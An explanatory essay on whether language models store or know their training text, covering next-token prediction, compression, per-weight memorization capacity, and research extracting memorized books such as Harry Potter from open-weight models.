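# Do language models know what their training text says?

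## What does a language model take from its training text, and what is in dispute?

A language model is a computer program that takes text and returns a probability for every word that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built on one. Developers train the model by adjusting it until its predictions closely fit an enormous body of text, called the corpus, which includes web pages, books, academic papers and forum discussions. Some people hold that a program that predicts the corpus so well must have absorbed what it says and therefore knows it, while others hold that the program has absorbed only statistics about words and knows nothing.

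The two camps mostly agree about how language models work. They disagree partly because loose descriptions, such as "it stores probabilities" or "it stores the internet", make one answer or the other look obvious.

### From a corpus to weights

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In English, most tokens are whole words. In other languages, tokens tend to be smaller. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. Each token has an index number, and the model receives the text as a list of those numbers.

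What comes out is a probability for each token in the vocabulary, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. In the textbook's illustration the input is "So long and thanks for", and the output gives "all" 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, with next to nothing for "wasn't". Multiplying such probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = P(w_1) \cdot P(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

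Here $w_1$ is the first token, $w_2$ the second, and the bar means "given".

The probabilities depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. They start out more or less random, and so do the predictions. Training then repeats one loop. The model computes probabilities for the next token in some passage of the corpus. The training program compares them with the token that really comes next, and measures the error as

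$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

The loss (in natural logarithms) is 0.82 if the passage continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". The program then changes the weights slightly, in the direction that would have made the actual token more probable, and repeats the process. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1951, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and is told the right answer after each wrong guess.

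Each position in the training text has exactly one next token, so the text itself contains no probabilities. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". One page may continue with "right", another with "around", and another with "back". Training on each continuation adjusts the same weights in a somewhat different direction, and the probabilities the model ends up computing are a compromise among them. These probabilities summarise many places in the text at once, which is a reason to doubt that they preserve each place separately.

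To generate text, software draws a token at random according to the probabilities (or takes the most probable one), adds it to the input and runs the model again. In the textbook's example, "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "So long and thanks for all". The software repeats this process until it selects a special marker for the end of the response. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

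### Why there is no list of probabilities inside

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts neural networks with n-gram tables, an older kind of language model. An n-gram table stores counts of how often each word follows each short run of words in the corpus. A neural network instead learns a function during training and can produce probabilities for sequences that training never included. The phrase "the model stores probabilities" suggests a table with one row for each possible beginning and one column for each possible next token, which is close to how an n-gram table works.

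The table would need too many rows to cover anything longer than a short phrase. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, the index numbers of tokens run past 100,000, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different prompts of twenty tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, roughly $4 \times 10^{11}$, and Meta trained it on a little over 15 trillion tokens. A model that size couldn't store a row for every prompt, and almost none of the prompts would appear in the corpus anyway.

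What the model holds is the weights. For each prompt it converts the tokens into vectors (lists of numbers), passes those through many layers of multiplication and addition, and only at the end do probabilities appear. They exist for that one prompt, and the next prompt requires a new computation. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives a prompt that makes the point nicely: "brink, brank" goes to "brunk", "spliffy, splaffy" goes to "spluffy", and then comes "crick, crack". The likely continuation is "cruck". It's hard to believe that this string stood anywhere in a corpus before Shanahan wrote it down, so there was nothing to look up. (Shanahan calls this pattern completion, and the example supports nothing grander than that.)

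*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) draws a related contrast with older AI "expert systems". To give the capital of France, an expert system looks up a stored statement, "Paris is the capital of France", and takes the answer from it. A neural network has no separate store of statements. Its weights determine how it processes the input, and a single weight generally does not correspond to a single rule or fact.

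None of this shows that the corpus's information is missing from the weights. The formula $n^2$ can produce every entry in a table of square numbers without containing the table. But it does mean that nobody can determine whether the information is there just by reading the weights.

### Base models, assistants and what they add

The loop described so far is pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model continues text, which is different from answering questions. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Lists of such requests are common on the web, so another request was a plausible continuation.

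Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it further. In instruction tuning, they train it to predict good responses to example requests. In preference alignment, a rater chooses between two responses to the same request, and developers adjust the weights to make the chosen one more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

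Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful case because its developers published the data and the intermediate versions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came a "midtraining" stage on another 100 billion selected tokens, then a stage for handling long documents. For the larger of the two model sizes, these three stages took about 47 days, and the later training took about 9. The team built three versions from the same base: a "Think" version that writes out its reasoning first, an "Instruct" version that answers directly, and an "RL-Zero" version that went straight from the base to training with rewards.

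The distinction between base model and assistant is blurry. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into midtraining, so their base model had already processed assistant-style text. The corpus also includes more than found text. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Researchers can still compare the two versions of a model. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this for several families of open models, following some of them through each stage of later training. The thesis in its subtitle is that later training changes how models "read out" what they represent. If this is right, an assistant's answers are an imperfect guide to what pretraining put into the weights.

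Shanahan thinks the description "probabilities derived from the corpus" still largely fits a model after later training. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half despises. Given "Boris Frump is a", the base model would offer praise or abuse with equal probability. After training on ratings, it might offer "well-known politician" instead. Shanahan says the result is still a model of the distribution of human text, slightly skewed towards what raters approve of, and is equivalent to a base model trained on a corpus with many extra texts by raters.

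That was a fair description of practice in 2022, but it fits less well now that developers also train on automatically checked answers at scale. When a program rewards a correct solution, the steps that led to it become more probable whether or not anybody has written similar steps, and the model's probabilities no longer estimate how often people write one word after another. Ratings can also introduce new claims. In a preference pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, about whether ketchup is a smoothie, the rater preferred a response falsely asserting that in the US all processed foods that come in a bottle are called "smoothies" over a plain "Yes".

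Many assistants also search the web or run other programs. The model outputs a search command, and the surrounding software runs the search and adds the result to the text the model is continuing. In the textbook's worked example, a question about the Apple Remote takes three searches, and the answer comes from a page returned by the last one. The search does not change the model's weights, and the retrieved text is gone once the conversation ends. A correct answer from a current assistant is therefore weak evidence about the corpus, unless we know that the assistant had no search tool and that later training did not supply the answer.

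### The argument and its opposite

With the machinery in place, the affirmative case has three steps:

1. The model stores probabilities derived from the corpus.
2. Storing those probabilities amounts to storing the corpus's information.
3. Whoever stores that information knows what the corpus says.

The first step also appears in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes building a model as exploring a large corpus and "extracting its probabilistic structure". As the previous pages suggest, this claim needs two corrections, though neither refutes it: the model stores weights from which it computes probabilities, and the claim fully holds only for base models.

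Many researchers also talk as though models come to know what their training text says. Jurafsky and Martin write that models acquire "enormous amounts of knowledge" simply by learning to predict words. A model can learn what kind of thing a dahlia is by predicting "flowers" after "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", and can learn about Virginia Woolf by predicting the author of "A Room of One's Own". *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the common term "parametric knowledge" for facts that training encodes implicitly in the weights, but it also notes that models retain frequent information, while rare information may be only partly there or missing.

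The opposite argument is that the model stores only probabilities of words, so it knows nothing. Shanahan makes this argument more carefully, and only about the model itself, without the software around it. He writes that such a model "doesn't 'really' know anything" because, at bottom, all it does is predict sequences. He considers the reply that training might have produced internal mechanisms that deserve the word "knowledge", but answers that no such mechanism can in itself be sensitive to whether a sentence is true.

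Some people in this dispute accept some of the three steps and reject others. Shanahan accepts that a model "stores" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but denies that this makes it a knower, since nobody thinks an encyclopedia knows where Burundi is. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, takes nearly the opposite position. Its *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) calls the company's models "learning machines, not databases" and compares ChatGPT to a teacher who has studied a great deal and can explain things without keeping the materials in her head. OpenAI thus denies that the model contains the text, yet compares the model to someone who plainly knows what the text said. The company has an interest here, because whether a model contains copies matters in copyright disputes, and it admits on the same page that models on rare occasions repeat text from training. The comparison still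 shows that storing and knowing are separate questions, and that a person can answer yes to either one and no to the other.

The argument that a language model knows what its training text says because it stores the information rests on an unstated premise, that storing information is enough for knowledge. If that were true, a hard disk with the corpus on it would know everything the corpus says. The argument that a model knows nothing because it only computes probabilities also rests on an unstated premise, that a system that computes probabilities cannot also have whatever knowing requires. That premise needs a reason, and "it only predicts words" doesn't supply one, because it describes the model's output and leaves open what the model has to contain to produce it.

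### Wording, content and fact

"Knowing what the corpus says" can itself mean several things. Take Shanahan's sentence "Burundi is south of Rwanda".

Somebody who knows a text's wording knows which words occur in it and in what order. In a model, this knowledge would show up as a high probability for "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is". Somebody who knows the content knows what the sentence states, that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, and can also say that Rwanda lies north of Burundi, even if the text never uses those words. Somebody who knows the fact knows that Burundi really does lie south of Rwanda.

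A reader can know what a sentence states without learning a fact about the real world. Shanahan's example is "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to the Shire". A reader of Tolkien's novels knows what this states, but the only fact to know is about the story. It is also possible to know the wording of a text without knowing anything it states. A child can know that "little" comes after "Twinkle, twinkle", even though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state anything that could be known.

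Ordinary errors have the same effect as fiction. A corpus from the web will contain both the correct statement that Burundi is south of Rwanda and somebody's slip that puts it north. Knowing the content of the whole corpus would include knowing that it contains both claims, but knowing the fact requires picking the right one. Pretraining applies the same loss to both sentences, to the novel and the rhyme, and to habits of writing. One of the textbook's examples is "The professor said that", after which a model may learn to predict "he" by the same process that teaches it to predict "Virginia Woolf". *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide for policymakers, warns that outputs reflect training data and the training process, and "not necessarily reality as humans experience it".

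The three-step argument looks most plausible for wording, where storing the text and knowing it are hardly distinguishable. It is harder to defend for content and hardest for fact. The opposite argument looks most plausible for fact, less so for content and least for wording. Shanahan's objection is about fact. He is willing to grant, at least for the sake of argument, that a model knows which words typically follow which, but he insists that this is different from knowing where Burundi is. He does not conclude that a model knows nothing in any sense.

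## Does storing the probabilities amount to storing the text?

The second step of the affirmative argument is that storing the probabilities derived from a corpus amounts to storing the corpus's information. Whether this is true depends on how much context the probabilities take into account. A corpus of fourteen tokens is enough to see it come out both ways:

> the cat sat on the mat . the dog sat on the rug .

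### A fourteen-token corpus

An n-gram table with one word of context lists what follows each word. Most of its rows list only one word, since "sat" is always followed by "on", and "on" by "the". The exception is the row for "the", which lists "cat", "mat", "dog" and "rug". Each follows "the" once, so each gets a probability of 1/4.

The table, the first word of the text and its length aren't enough to rebuild the rest. The word "the" comes up four times, each time with four equally likely successors. Choosing one of four takes two bits (two yes-or-no answers), so rebuilding the text takes eight bits that the table doesn't supply. Without them, "the cat sat on the dog" is as good a guess as "the cat sat on the mat", even though every probability in the table is correct and comes from the corpus.

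Longer contexts leave fewer choices. Given as many opening words as the table uses for context, the rest of the text takes this many extra bits:

| Words of context | Contexts with more than one successor | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "the" (four successors) | 8 |
| 2 | "on the" (two successors) | 2 |
| 3 | "sat on the" (two successors) | 2 |
| 4 | none | 0 |

With four words of context, "cat sat on the" is followed only by "mat", and "dog sat on the" is followed only by "rug". Given the opening words, you can reconstruct the whole text from the table, so the table is the text in another format. It is an inefficient one, using ten rows of five words each to hold fourteen words.

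(These figures use only the table's probabilities. Someone with the raw counts could cross off each entry after using it and solve the whole thing like a jigsaw. That leaves twelve possible texts for the one-word table and just one for the three-word table. But a language model doesn't predict in this way.)

The same reasoning applies to a corpus of any size. Once the context is longer than the longest passage that occurs twice, every context has only one possible next word, so the table and the opening words determine the entire corpus. On the web, where people copy whole pages, that context would have to be very long. The second step of the argument is therefore true only of tables with long enough contexts and exact probabilities.

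### An index that keeps everything

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built something close to this limiting case for real corpora in *Infini-gram*. An ordinary table would have been far too big, because even with only four tokens of context it would take up 28 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Their system, infini-gram, instead stores the corpus itself and a list of every position in it, sorted by the text that starts there. All the positions where a phrase occurs are next to each other in the list, so a program can count them by finding the first and the last. The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for the position.

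Given a prompt, infini-gram finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and counts what comes next in those places:

$$P(w \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{longest matching ending, then } w)}{\text{count}(\text{longest matching ending})}$$

For the prompt "my cat sat on the", the longest ending that appears in the toy corpus is "cat sat on the", and "mat" gets a probability of 1.

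Infini-gram clearly stores the text, but it predicts new text only moderately well. Liu and colleagues tested it on documents from outside the index, after removing indexed documents that overlapped heavily with them. It predicted 47% of the tokens correctly, against 29% for a table with four tokens of context. For more than half of the tokens, the index contained only one continuation, which was right 75% of the time. Infini-gram was good at finishing long words and stock phrases ("born in") but poor at recalling facts, such as the first token of a name. Liu and colleagues suspect that the matched context contains too little information to recall facts.

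When Llama 2, a family of neural models from Meta, gave the actual next token a very low probability, infini-gram still predicted more than 20% of those tokens correctly. This suggests that the full text contains useful detail that the neural model lacks, but Meta trained Llama 2 on a different collection of documents, which may explain part of the result.

### Prediction as compression

The number of extra bits is a measure of how much of a text is missing from a model, and it works for any model that produces probabilities. It goes back to Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948. If a model gives a token probability $p$, the shortest code for that token takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a whole text takes

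$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

A token with a probability of 1/4 takes two bits to encode, and a certain one takes none. The total number of bits for a text is the training loss summed over its tokens, apart from the base of the logarithm. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, point out that training a model to predict therefore also trains it to compress, even if its developers never use it for that. Researchers still use the formula. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), for example, uses it to explain why compression depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts.

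Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, uses these probabilities to turn the text into an actual file. With the one-word table, the encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the probabilities of the next word. After the opening "the", it assigns the first quarter to "cat", the next to "dog", the next to "mat" and the last to "rug". The text continues with "cat", so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.25. The words "sat on the" are certain and leave the interval as it is. The next word is "mat", so the encoder keeps the third quarter of what remains. At the end of the text the interval runs from 39/256 to 40/256, and the encoder writes 39/256 in binary as the 8 bits 00100111. The decoder has the same table, makes the same divisions, and at each point picks the word whose portion contains the number. A language model can replace the table, as *Understanding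 LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) explains. The encoder and decoder then both compute new probabilities at every token.

Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of English Wikipedia. The standard program gzip shrank it to 32.3% of its original size, and the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 shrank it to 8.9%. But decoding the text also requires the model's weights, which take up about 14 gigabytes. With the weights included, the compressed version was 1,408.9% of the original size.

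A short code isn't evidence that a model has stored the data, either. The same Llama 2 model shrank recordings of speech to 23.1% of their size, while FLAC, a format designed for audio, shrank them to 30.3%. Meta trained Llama 2 mainly on text, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the recordings. It could instead use patterns in the earlier part of each clip to predict what came next.

What this means for the second step is that the text comes back from the model and the code together. The model holds a passage by itself only if the code shrinks to almost nothing, which requires a probability near 1 for nearly every token. The costs add up quickly. In a passage of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, the code takes about 1.5 bits, and software that draws tokens at random would get the whole passage right about one time in three. At 0.9 each, the code takes 15 bits and the chance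 drops to about 1 in 38,000. (Software that always takes the most probable token can do better, since the right token then only has to come out on top each time.)

### How many bits fit into a weight?

Most of what a model contributes to a passage has nothing to do with having processed that passage before. Any decent model of English saves bits on any English text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that asks for $2^{100}$ and supplies the 31-digit answer. A model that can multiply doesn't need to have memorised the answer. They therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that represents the data in general, and count only the bits that the trained model saves on top:

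$$\text{memorised bits} = \max(0,\ L_{\text{reference}} - L_{\text{trained}})$$

If a passage takes 250 bits to encode with the reference model and 200 with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it.

To find the most a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues used random training data, which has no patterns to learn. They drew sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried exactly 11 bits, and trained small GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million weights. As they enlarged the dataset, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 binary digits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra digits held no data.

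Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, arrived at about 2 bits per weight by counting facts. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and generated biographies from sentence templates. Because they picked the attributes at random from lists of known length, they could calculate how much information the attributes contained. A university chosen from 300 contains about 8 bits, and all the attributes of one person contain about 47. At 2 bits per weight, storing one person takes roughly 25 weights. In the main experiments, each person's facts stayed fixed while the choice and order of the sentences varied, so the figure measures stored facts, and a model could score perfectly without storing the wording of any one biography.

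*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a much lower figure, 0.785 bits. Song and Ye needed a capacity estimate to study when small models memorise and when they generalise. Their models had only two layers and, for this measurement, about 5,600 to 20,700 weights. Each training example had four random tokens and a random label, and only the label counted.

These figures come from different ways of counting and training, so they are not rival measurements of one constant. Morris and colleagues counted every bit of the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, although their models also had to use some of their weights for names and sentences. Song and Ye trained with strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Both make memorizing harder. Song and Ye also scored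 what the model had retained at the end of training, using a method that subtracts heavily for confident errors. It is unclear how much each difference contributes to the gap between the figures. Song and Ye describe theirs as storage achieved on the datasets they tried, rather than an upper limit for the design.

How much a model stores also depends on how much it is trained. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 1 bit per weight after 100 exposures to each fact, and 2 bits only after about 1,000. Rounding the finished weights to 8 binary digits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 cut it to 0.7 bits per weight.

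### Fifteen trillion tokens in 3.6 gigabytes

Even the highest of these estimates leaves little room for a modern corpus. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, puts the training corpus at about 15 trillion tokens, and Morris and colleagues give the same number for the version with 8 billion weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, that version could hold

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits} = 3.6 \text{ gigabytes}$$

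Divided among 15 trillion tokens, this is about 0.002 bits per token, or one bit for every 520 tokens.

*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) reports that the Llama 3 tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token in English. At the rate at which Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia, storing a token of that length would take about 2.8 bits, nearly 1,500 times what is available. This estimate is rough because web text may compress worse than Wikipedia, and Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models hundreds of times smaller than Llama 3 8B. But the model would fall far short even if all 16 bits of every weight stored only text, since that would provide less than 0.01 bits per token.

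So a neural language model of this kind does not store its corpus, and the second step fails as a claim about the whole corpus. But a tiny average is consistent with a model storing a lot of particular texts, and with researchers recovering whole books from it. At 2.8 bits per token, 3.6 gigabytes is enough for about 10 billion tokens, or 100,000 books of 100,000 tokens each, if the model held nothing else.

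If facts take up room in the weights, researchers should be able to estimate a model's size from the facts it can recall. Bojie Li (not Allen-Zhu's co-author) attempts this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, about things like the year an institution opened or the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. A model can't derive such answers from other knowledge, so it must have stored them. Across 93 models whose sizes are public, a tenfold increase in weights went with a score about 16 percentage points higher. Models of equal size got no better at these questions between September 2023 and June 2026, although other researchers estimate that smaller models have been rapidly catching up with larger ones on reasoning tests.

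The method can be run in reverse to estimate the size of models whose makers keep it secret, but only to within a factor of about three in either direction. For GPT-5.5 the estimate is 4.7 trillion weights, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The method underestimates models that often decline to answer. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is far below that for Opus 4.6, which Li attributes to more refusals. The choice of questions also favours the finding that size matters, because Li graded them using six models of increasing size and dropped about 15% of them because a smaller model succeeded where a larger one failed. This can't explain all of the finding, since most of the 93 models played no part in the grading, and the pattern is what we would expect from the capacity experiments.

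### What is kept and what is lost

A passage that appears a thousand times in training influences the weights far more than one that appears once. Li's results fit this pattern. Nearly all models answer the easiest questions correctly, but even the strongest get only about a quarter of the hardest ones right, some of them probably by luck. A model with 1.6 trillion weights couldn't reliably name both the field and one work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations.

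Whether a model stores a fact depends on how often the fact is repeated, what else is in the corpus, and whether something in the text marks the good sources. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much junk text and gave each useful fact 100 exposures. The models stored only a twentieth as many useful facts as they did without the junk. When the experimenters put a special token in front of the useful text, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, the models stored half as many as they did without the junk.

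Regularities survive best, because one rule saves bits in many places. Song and Ye trained small models on division in modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. They trained on half of all possible problems and tested on the other half. In several cases, the smallest models to get nearly everything right had slightly fewer weights than they would have needed, by the capacity estimate, to memorize the training answers, so they had learned something more compact than the list of answers.

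Morris and colleagues suggest an explanation for this kind of shift. When they trained models on real web text, the models memorised individual passages until they were full, and only then began to improve on new text. One theory, they write, is that a model with no space left has to share information between passages, and that this sharing produces general patterns. But many of Song and Ye's small models generalised straight away even though they had room to memorise every answer. In those cases, learning the rule was faster than memorising random labels. A shortage of space may push a model towards general patterns, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

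When the dataset was large enough, the models in Morris and colleagues' experiments completed passages from the training data no more often than passages outside it, so their successes came from general skill. But the researchers had carefully removed duplicates from the data, and real corpora contain many.

### Is a language model a blurry JPEG of the web?

The best-known description of this loss is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science fiction writer Chiang (2023), which compares language models to JPEG, a format that shrinks photographs by discarding detail. Chiang begins with German builders who copied a floor plan on a Xerox photocopier. The rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but on the copy all three were labelled 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored one image for all the labels it classed as similar. The copy was sharp, so it didn't look wrong.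 Chiang thinks a model's false statements arise in the same way, because most of the original text is gone and the gaps are filled with text that looks like the rest.

If anything, he underestimated the loss. He imagines squeezing the web into a hundredth of its size, but by the estimates above, Llama 3 8B has about one byte of capacity for every 16,000 bytes of its corpus. Li offers some support for his account of errors, finding that how often two models give the same wrong answer about obscure facts helps to reveal whether they share weights. This would be expected if the errors come from something fixed in the weights, like the photocopier's single stored label.

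A language model can reproduce a passage word for word if the corpus repeats it often enough, while a page that appeared once may leave only a slight adjustment of the weights. Chiang writes of his imagined archive that "you'll never get an exact match, because the words aren't what's being stored", and he applies this to ChatGPT. A uniform blur would have that effect, but the loss in a language model is very uneven. A closer analogy would be a photograph with a few perfectly sharp faces and most of the crowd missing.

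He also says that these models don't perform lossless compression, which is true of a chatbot answering questions. Compression that combines a model with an arithmetic code is lossless, because a decoder with the same model can recover the text exactly from the code. Information is lost when someone discards the code and keeps only the weights.

The strongest reason not to treat "compressed" as "merely blurred" comes from Chiang's own discussion of arithmetic. He notes that the best way to compress a million worked sums is to derive the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator, which would also solve sums that were never in the file. He thought language models had failed to do this because GPT-3 got only about 10% of five-digit additions and subtractions right, but that result covers only one model from 2020. Song and Ye's much smaller networks worked out how to divide from examples and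 got at least 98% of unseen problems right. Their result shows that training on prediction can leave a rule in the weights as well as a blurred copy of the examples. The networks learned from bare equations rather than prose, though, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on the web learns economics in the same way.

Chiang predicts that OpenAI would try to keep model-written text out of GPT-4's training data, and he proposes a test for his comparison. Repeatedly saving a JPEG makes it worse, so the analogy would no longer apply if companies became willing to train new models on the output of old ones and that output were as good as the original text. OpenAI now lists synthetic data among its training material, so it is willing to do this. But developers choose which generated text to train on and can check some of it for correctness first, so its use is weak evidence of the quality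 of the average answer.

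## How much of the text can be got back out, and does that make the model a copy?

A model far too small to hold all of its training text could still hold whole books. Researchers test this by trying to extract particular books from models. Courts and data protection authorities face a similar question, because a company that distributes a model containing a novel may be distributing copies of the novel.

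### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, define these terms for lawyers. A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could use any means to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Extraction is when a user deliberately prompts the model to generate such a copy. Regurgitation is when the model generates one, whether or not the user intended it.

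Whether a model has memorized a passage depends on its weights, so it is settled once training ends. Extraction and regurgitation happen later, when somebody uses the model. If a long passage comes out that the user didn't put in, the weights must have held it, but a failed extraction doesn't show that the passage is missing, because the researcher may have used the wrong prompt.

The words "that specific piece" limit memorization to copies of particular items in the training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate this with image generators. Given the name Ann Graham Lotz, Stable Diffusion produced a grainy but unmistakable copy of one photograph from its training data, which is memorization. Another image generator produced a recognisable Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, which isn't memorization because no such picture existed to be copied. Similarly, a language model can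 summarise a novel or imitate its style without having memorized a sentence of it.

"Memorization" in this sense does not imply human-like memory. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, call the word an unfortunate choice because it suggests a student preparing for an exam.

### Measuring extraction by probability

The usual test takes 100 consecutive tokens of a text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 37 words of English, which is long enough to make coincidence very unlikely. Many older studies had the software choose the most probable token each time and recorded a yes or a no. But software usually draws tokens at random, so it is more informative to know how often the passage would come out. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted)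 books from open-weight language models*, calculate this by multiplying the probabilities of the 50 target tokens. They don't need to generate any text. They run the model once over the known passage and read off the probability it gives to each actual token. The result depends heavily on the average probability per token (here the geometric mean, the number that gives the same product when multiplied by itself 50 times):

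| Average probability per token | Chance of getting all 50 right |
|---|---|
| 0.986 | about 1 in 2 |
| 0.9 | about 1 in 200 |
| 0.871 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 1,000,000,000,000,000 |

A model that gives every correct token in a passage a probability of one half is predicting very well by ordinary standards, but it would almost never reproduce the whole passage.

Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token passage as extracted if the model has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it. This threshold is stricter than it may sound, because it means the model needs only about 10 more bits to specify the whole passage. At the rate at which Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia, 50 tokens of ordinary prose would take about 140 bits.

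The researchers also checked that the threshold doesn't catch text that a model can predict without having memorized it. They ran the procedure on books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting the training data for its Llama 3.1 models. In one novel, with roughly 62,000 test passages, no passage reached a probability of even 1 in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. They then tested Phi 4, a model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The few passages they could extract were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama, which were very likely in Phi 4's training data from other sources.

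### Two hundred books and fourteen models

Cooper and colleagues applied this test to 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books that several developers used for training. The researchers chose half of the 200 at random and the other half by hand, including books by authors who were suing Meta, popular titles and some obscure ones. They started a new 100-token passage every 10 characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated each book's coverage, the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted 50-token stretch.

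Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. But the exceptions were extreme, as a comparison of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim* shows:

| Model | Book | Coverage at a chance of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
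| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had both books in their training data. Averages almost completely hide this variation in memorization. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

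Popularity explains part of the spread, presumably because people quote and copy popular books all over the web. The seven largest models memorized the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations that many websites repeat. But the developer's choices also matter. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 3.9% and 5.8% for similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Among Meta's own models, newer versions typically memorized more from particular books than older ones of similar size.

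The figures also depend on how much of the book the researchers include in each prompt. They extracted about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Longer prompts did not recover all the text, however, and for some books they made little difference.

### From six tokens to 304 pages

Extracting a book in 50-token pieces requires already having the book, to supply the prompts and recognise the right answers. This allows an objection that the economist Tyler Cowen made as a joke about the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI. If you measure a toothpick in exactly the right units and translate the result in the right way, you can read today's *Times* off it. The text is in the instructions for reading the toothpick, and on this view the text extracted from a language model is likewise in the prompts.

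Comparing how much information goes in with how much comes out answers Cowen. The instructions for the toothpick would have to be as long as the newspaper. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the six-token opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had the software search for the most probable continuation, 50 tokens at a time. After the opening, the model worked from its own output, except that it tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the program inserted the next chapter's heading. This produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

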